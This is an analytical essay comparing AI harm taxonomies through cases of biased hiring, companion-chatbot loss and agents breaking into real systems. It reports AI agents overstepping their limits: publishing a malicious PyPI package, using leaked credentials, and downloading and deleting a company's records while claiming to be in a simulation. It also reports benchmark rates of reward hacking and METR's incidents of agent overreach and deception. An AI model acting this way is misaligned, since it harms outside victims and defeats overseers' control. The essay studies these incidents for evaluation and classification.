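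One of the tracker's 17 benchmarks measures reward hacking, defined here as an agent cheating to complete an ordinary task. Gray Swan runs each model through 25 scenarios and reports the average share of runs in which the model cheated. The rates for Claude come from TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, and the rates for Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

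| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Even a low rate of cheating can matter, because agents may have many chances to cheat each day. If a company's agents had 100 chances a day and cheated as often as they did in the tests, agents running GPT-6.2 Astra would cheat about once a day and those running Gemini 3.8 Flash about 63 times. Gray Swan therefore says developers should aim for a rate very close to zero.

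The taxonomies published between 2021 and 2023 by DeepMind and by Shelby and colleagues have no category for this behaviour. A developer who wrote tests from their headings would probably ask the model questions and check the answers, not leave an agent alone with a task it could fake. The MIT Repository's misalignment category does cover this kind of cheating.

Gray Swan classifies cheating under loss of control, one of its catastrophic risks. Quoted by TechRadar, it argues that a model learns to cheat when training rewards it for passing a check, and that cheating on minor tasks "points to larger problems" when more is at stake. Research on reward hacking supports the first claim well. The second is a prediction, since the benchmark covers ordinary tasks and can't show how the same model would behave if it controlled a power station. Someone concerned mainly with today's users could reasonably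 classify the same results as a reliability problem.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, also provides evidence from outside such tests. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against a user's intention. METR scores each case for overreach (how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task) and deception (what it did to hide its actions), and 25 cases involved some of both. The collection shows that such behaviour occurs but not how often. Both scores describe what the agent did, so a taxonomy of harms is still needed to record what happened to the user.

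## Three harms classified under each taxonomy

The table classifies three hypothetical harms under six taxonomies. In the first, a model ranks job applicants unfairly. In the second, a user who depends on an AI companion grieves when its maker withdraws it. In the third, an AI agent breaks into a real company during a test. "None" means no category clearly fits.

| Scheme | Unfair ranking of applicants | Dependence on a companion, then its loss | Agent breaks into a real company |
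|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 distinction | Allocative harm | None | None |
| DeepMind, 2022 | Discrimination, hate speech and exclusion | Human-computer interaction harms for the dependence; none for the loss | None |
| DeepMind, 2023 | Representation and toxicity harms | Human autonomy and integrity harms for the dependence; none for the loss | None |
| Shelby and colleagues | Allocative: opportunity loss | Interpersonal: diminished health and well-being | Interpersonal: privacy violation, in part |
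| MIT Repository | Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | Overreliance and unsafe use for the dependence; none for the loss | AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values |
| Reddit taxonomy | Automated hiring, recruitment and evaluation bias | Addiction and dependency; grief from companion discontinuation | Runaway agent actions, in part |

### The unfair ranking

Every scheme includes the first harm, but they differ on who the victim is and what would help. In 2022, Weidinger and colleagues attributed the harm to stereotypes in the training text, which can lead to people losing opportunities when the model is put to a "downstream" use such as hiring. Most of their remedies concern training, such as documenting which groups appear in the data or training the model further on text that counters stereotypes. These might protect future applicants but would not help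 anyone the software has already rejected.

DeepMind's 2023 revision removed the word "discrimination" from the area's name. Someone who read only the headings might not look for a ranking under "representation and toxicity", because a ranking by itself doesn't portray anyone.

Shelby and colleagues come closest to describing the case, since their examples of opportunity loss include systems that match employers with candidates and put men's résumés first. But they define allocative harm as harm to historically marginalised groups. Some of the models in Gao and colleagues' audit favoured Black names, and this definition does not clearly cover a white applicant who lost an interview because of one of those models. *The AI risk repository* covers that applicant, because its definition refers to unequal treatment of "individuals or groups".

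The Repository poses a different difficulty because it separates unfair discrimination from unequal performance across groups. If the software can't read foreign qualifications and so ranks immigrants almost at random, that is unequal performance, but the rejected immigrants may see only discrimination. When Rowe and colleagues compared their Reddit taxonomy with the Repository, they matched their single category for hiring bias to three Repository subdomains: discrimination, unequal performance, and increased inequality with worse jobs.

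The Reddit category covers only employment, and its definition attributes the harm to biased training data. In the posts, job seekers also object to "one-way" interviews with software, secret criteria and the lack of adjustments for disabled people. An employer could equalise interview rates between groups without addressing any of these complaints.

### The companion and its withdrawal

Many young people use AI for companionship. Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital interviewed 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries between May and August 2026. Infobae's *Un tercio de los jóvenes de 15 a 22 años usa chatbots* (2026) reports that 33% had used AI for companionship. Khaberni's *دراسة* describes this as an average across countries and gives 26% for the United States. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) at Elon University found that 27% of American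 adults who use the internet have social interactions with language models.

None of these figures measures dependence, since a person can use a companion without relying on it. The Gallup study did find a link with loneliness. Khaberni reports that, after adjustment for other factors, companion users had 70% higher odds of being very lonely. That is less than it may sound. If 20% of non-users were very lonely, their odds would be 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25. Odds 70% higher would be 0.425, which corresponds to

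0.425 / (1 + 0.425) ≈ 30% of users.

The study shows only an association. Lonely people may turn to chatbots, chatbots may make people lonelier, or something else may cause both. The samples are also weak because in 14 of the 16 countries Gallup surveyed people online without selecting them at random.

Following people over time can give better evidence of which comes first. The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) describes a study that tracked more than 2,000 people in English-speaking countries, and major events in their lives, for 12 months. According to the article, talking to a chatbot did not make people less lonely.

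The 2017 distinction does not cover this harm, because a company that withdraws a companion from everybody has not distributed anything unfairly between groups. Character.AI, a companion service that restricted users under 18 in October 2025, is harder to classify. Crawford's wording covers any system that withholds a resource, so it might include those teenagers. Blodgett and colleagues' definition requires unfairness, and a rule meant to protect children may well be fair. Even if the teenagers' exclusion counts as an allocative harm, that term does not cover their attachment to the companions.

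DeepMind's 2022 entry on overreliance only partly covers dependence on a companion chatbot. It concerns people who put "undue confidence" in a chatbot because they credit it with human qualities, but someone may know that a companion is a program and still need it every evening. The suggested remedies include filtering out a chatbot's references to a "self". This might prevent some attachments, but a user who is already attached could experience the sudden change as another loss.

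The Repository's definition of overreliance is a better match because it includes emotional dependence, inappropriate relationships with AI and weaker social ties. Like DeepMind's, it does not cover what happens when the relationship ends.

The cause of the loss is even harder to code. In the Repository's causal scheme, an expected result counts as intentional even if nobody wanted it. When OpenAI first withdrew GPT-4o, users protested and the company briefly restored the model. A coder could reasonably classify users' grief at the first withdrawal as unintentional and their grief at the final withdrawal as intentional, because by then the company had seen how users reacted.

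In Shelby and colleagues' taxonomy, both the dependence and the grief fit under diminished health and well-being, which includes emotional manipulation and distress. This category falls under interpersonal harms, which is awkward because those harms are supposed to affect relations between people, and a companion isn't a person. But Shelby and colleagues add that interpersonal harms can also damage someone's sense of self and control over their life, which makes the placement reasonable.

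Of the six taxonomies, only the Reddit taxonomy has a category for the loss. That category overlaps with dependency, whose definition includes "withdrawal symptoms" when users are separated from the AI, and with a third category for companies that remove features without notice. Rowe and colleagues classify missing an old model's tone as companion grief, though another coder could classify it as a complaint about a service change. The choice affects the remedy, because a company that treats the harm as grief may try to prevent attachment, while one that treats it as a service change may keep the old model available.

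### Agents that broke into real systems

The third harm has occurred several times. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four incidents in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. All four happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a practice machine and find hidden information. The prompts stated that Claude had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open. None of the prompts specified which systems Claude was allowed to attack.

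Claude Mythos 5 went furthest. It registered an account with PyPI, the public store from which most Python software is installed, and published three versions of a malicious package, which fifteen systems installed. It then used credentials leaked by one of those systems to enter a security company's database, writing throughout the episode that it was in a simulation.

Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, whose name was similar to that of the fictional one in the exercise, but assumed that it was a permitted target. The model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. A third model, which Anthropic uses internally, spent a long time checking whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. It stopped its attack when it realised the mistake. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems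 after it was unable to abort its task.

Weidinger and colleagues define malicious uses as risks from "humans intentionally using the LM to cause harm", which excludes these cases. The testers told the models to carry out an attack, but they did so to measure Claude's abilities against a fictional target, and nobody wanted a real company to lose its data. If an instruction to attack were enough, every authorised security test would count as malicious. The definition covers only human intentions, so the model's own wouldn't count, and Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise.

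The other risk areas in DeepMind's 2022 taxonomy don't fit any better. An information hazard involves information that a model learned or inferred from its training data, whereas Claude took these records from somebody else's computer. The 2023 revision has no suitable category either. But the incidents do support Weidinger and colleagues' argument for testing more than single components. The break-ins required an open connection, a prompt that set no limits and a model willing to continue, and testing only one of these could have missed the danger.

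The case fits the definition of the Repository's misalignment subdomain, which covers systems that act in conflict with ethical standards or with the goals of their designers or users. It does not fit the subdomain's title, which refers to an AI "pursuing its own goals", because Claude was pursuing the goal it had been given. The neighbouring subdomain on dangerous capabilities mentions cyber-offence, so a coder could also defend placing the case there.

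A more basic question is whether the models were misaligned or merely mistaken. If Mythos 5 had honestly and reasonably believed that it was in a simulation, its attack would look more like a failure of robustness. In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures. It changed its assessment after researchers restarted Mythos 5 partway through the incident and edited the evidence it saw. Making it clearer that the systems were real did not meaningfully change the model's behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model that saw the same outputs without the earlier conversation were much more likely to recognise a real system.

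Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence in a way that justified continuing, and it now classifies the behaviour as misalignment. The company was assessing its own models, and it has given METR access for an independent investigation. Even so, the experiments support the new classification better than the model's own statements supported the old one. Someone classifying the case from a newspaper report could not have run those experiments.

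Even the timing of the harm is hard to classify. Anthropic runs tests of this kind before releasing a model, so the Repository's causal scheme would probably classify the break-ins as pre-deployment, together with problems such as poor training data. But the victims were outside companies whose systems were already in use.

Shelby and colleagues' scheme covers part of the damage. People whose data Opus 4.7 downloaded suffered a privacy violation, regardless of what the model or its testers intended. The deleted records are harder to classify because the scheme defines service loss as worse performance for particular social groups.

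The case only partly matches two categories in the Reddit taxonomy. The category for AI-assisted malware requires "threat actors", and this case had none. The category for runaway agents covers destructive actions without human confirmation, but its definition describes unprompted actions and harm to the agent's own users. An administrator whose system had installed the PyPI package might post about a compromised software supplier, and a coder would then put the same event in a third category.

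Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions on the internet. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so the setup error that contributed to the other incidents can't explain this one.

### Why the categories overlap

All six taxonomies include unfair treatment of social groups, the oldest and best-studied of the three problems. They differ on the other two partly because they classify harms by different criteria. The 2017 distinction is based on the kind of injury a group suffers, while Shelby and colleagues classify harms mostly by who is harmed and on what scale. DeepMind's list mixes criteria, defining information hazards by what a model reveals, malicious uses by a person's intent, and human-computer interaction harms by the setting. The Reddit taxonomy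 is based on what people complain about.

Categories inevitably overlap in a list that sorts harms by more than one principle. If an employer deliberately tells a model to reject women, the result is both discrimination and malicious use. The Repository reduces this problem by recording intention and timing separately, but it still has a domain for malicious actors, so intention appears in both of its schemes.

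None of the six schemes ranks the three harms by severity. A rejected applicant who finds another job the next day and one who loses her home would both be classified under opportunity loss. Rowe and colleagues recorded how serious each Reddit user seemed to consider the harm, which is useful but doesn't measure the actual damage.

Anthropic's colour-coded ratings of the break-ins measure how badly each model behaved, so they can't replace an estimate of what the victims lost. Mythos 5 received the worst ratings because it ignored strong evidence that its surroundings were real. Opus 4.7 received milder ratings, although it had deleted a real company's records.

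### How often coders agree

If a category is clear, two people should usually apply it in the same way. The two researchers who checked the labels on Reddit posts for Rowe and colleagues agreed in 71.7% of cases. Some of that agreement could be luck, so statisticians correct for it with

score = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ),

where Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Two common versions of this score gave very different results: 0.309 for Cohen's kappa and 0.645 for Gwet's AC1. Solving the formula for Pₑ explains why:

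kappa: (0.717 − 0.309) / (1 − 0.309) ≈ 0.59
AC1: (0.717 − 0.645) / (1 − 0.645) ≈ 0.20.

Kappa corrects for far more chance agreement than AC1 does because the researchers judged most of the labels correct, and two people who nearly always answer "correct" will often agree by chance. AC1 is probably the fairer measure here. But the researchers only had to judge labels that a model had already chosen, which is easier than ordinary coding. They would probably have agreed less if each had chosen from the 59 possible labels without seeing the model's choices.

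The same researchers agreed more often when they compared categories with each other. When they judged whether the Reddit taxonomy covered each of the Repository's 24 subdomains, they gave the same answer for 21. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but it makes sense that definitions are easier to match than untidy accounts of real events.

In another check, the researchers agreed in 12 of 14 cases about whether the model had correctly identified who was harmed, but in only 9 of 12 about whether it had correctly identified who was using the AI. The user's identity was missing from many posts. These samples are tiny, so the difference could be chance. If it holds up, sorting harms by the user's intent will be harder than sorting them by victim, because a coder who can't identify the user is unlikely to know what the user wanted.

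More specific wording helps, as it did with Sparrow's rules. Jiao and colleagues adapted Shelby and colleagues' categories, and their coders scored 0.73 using the adapted version. The Repository's categories have no such score.

### Choosing a scheme for a purpose

For auditing a product, Shelby and colleagues' taxonomy is the best starting point, because it focuses on the people affected and works for products that combine several models. An auditor of a hiring tool could start with opportunity loss, then ask whether the tool's interview software understands every applicant and what it infers about their private lives. DeepMind's three layers from 2023 can then help the auditor choose tests, such as comparing the rankings, observing how recruiters use them, and tracking who gets hired. The auditor will still need a standard for what result is acceptable. Weidinger and colleagues point out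 that what counts as "safe enough" depends on the application, and that somebody has to decide who sets the threshold.

Rules for training a model have to describe behaviour, so a ban on threats is useful but "opportunity loss" is not. DeepMind's 2022 areas have already been used to write such rules for a chatbot, but they offer little for agents. The incident reports are a better source of rules for agents, such as a rule to confirm that a target is authorised before attacking it.

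Such a rule might well have helped with Opus 4.7, which went ahead much less often when Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorised. Mythos 5 is less encouraging because it continued despite strong evidence that it could do real harm. In a simulated version of its exercise, it took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Additional alignment training may explain some of the improvement, since Anthropic found that it reduced biased reasoning, but 30% is still far too high for an agent with access to real systems.

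The Repository's two schemes work best together for tracking incidents, if coders can assign more than one category. A record of the Opus 4.7 case could then include both the misalignment and the loss of privacy. The record should also have separate fields for the victim and the severity. Coders should be able to revise the cause as evidence arrives, as Anthropic did between July and September. The Reddit taxonomy usefully supplements these schemes by covering complaints that never reach the news. Posts about withdrawn companions rose within days of the changes that caused them.

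The Repository is also the best of the six for setting research priorities, because it includes subjects that individual users rarely write about, such as the concentration of power. The Repository suggests combining its categories with experts' ratings, which is essential because the number of entries on a subject doesn't measure its importance.

The 2017 distinction is too narrow for any of these purposes on its own, but it is the most useful of the six for designing a study of bias. Researchers who use it have to decide whether they are measuring what a system gives people or how it portrays them, which matters because a hiring model can do well on one measure and badly on the other.
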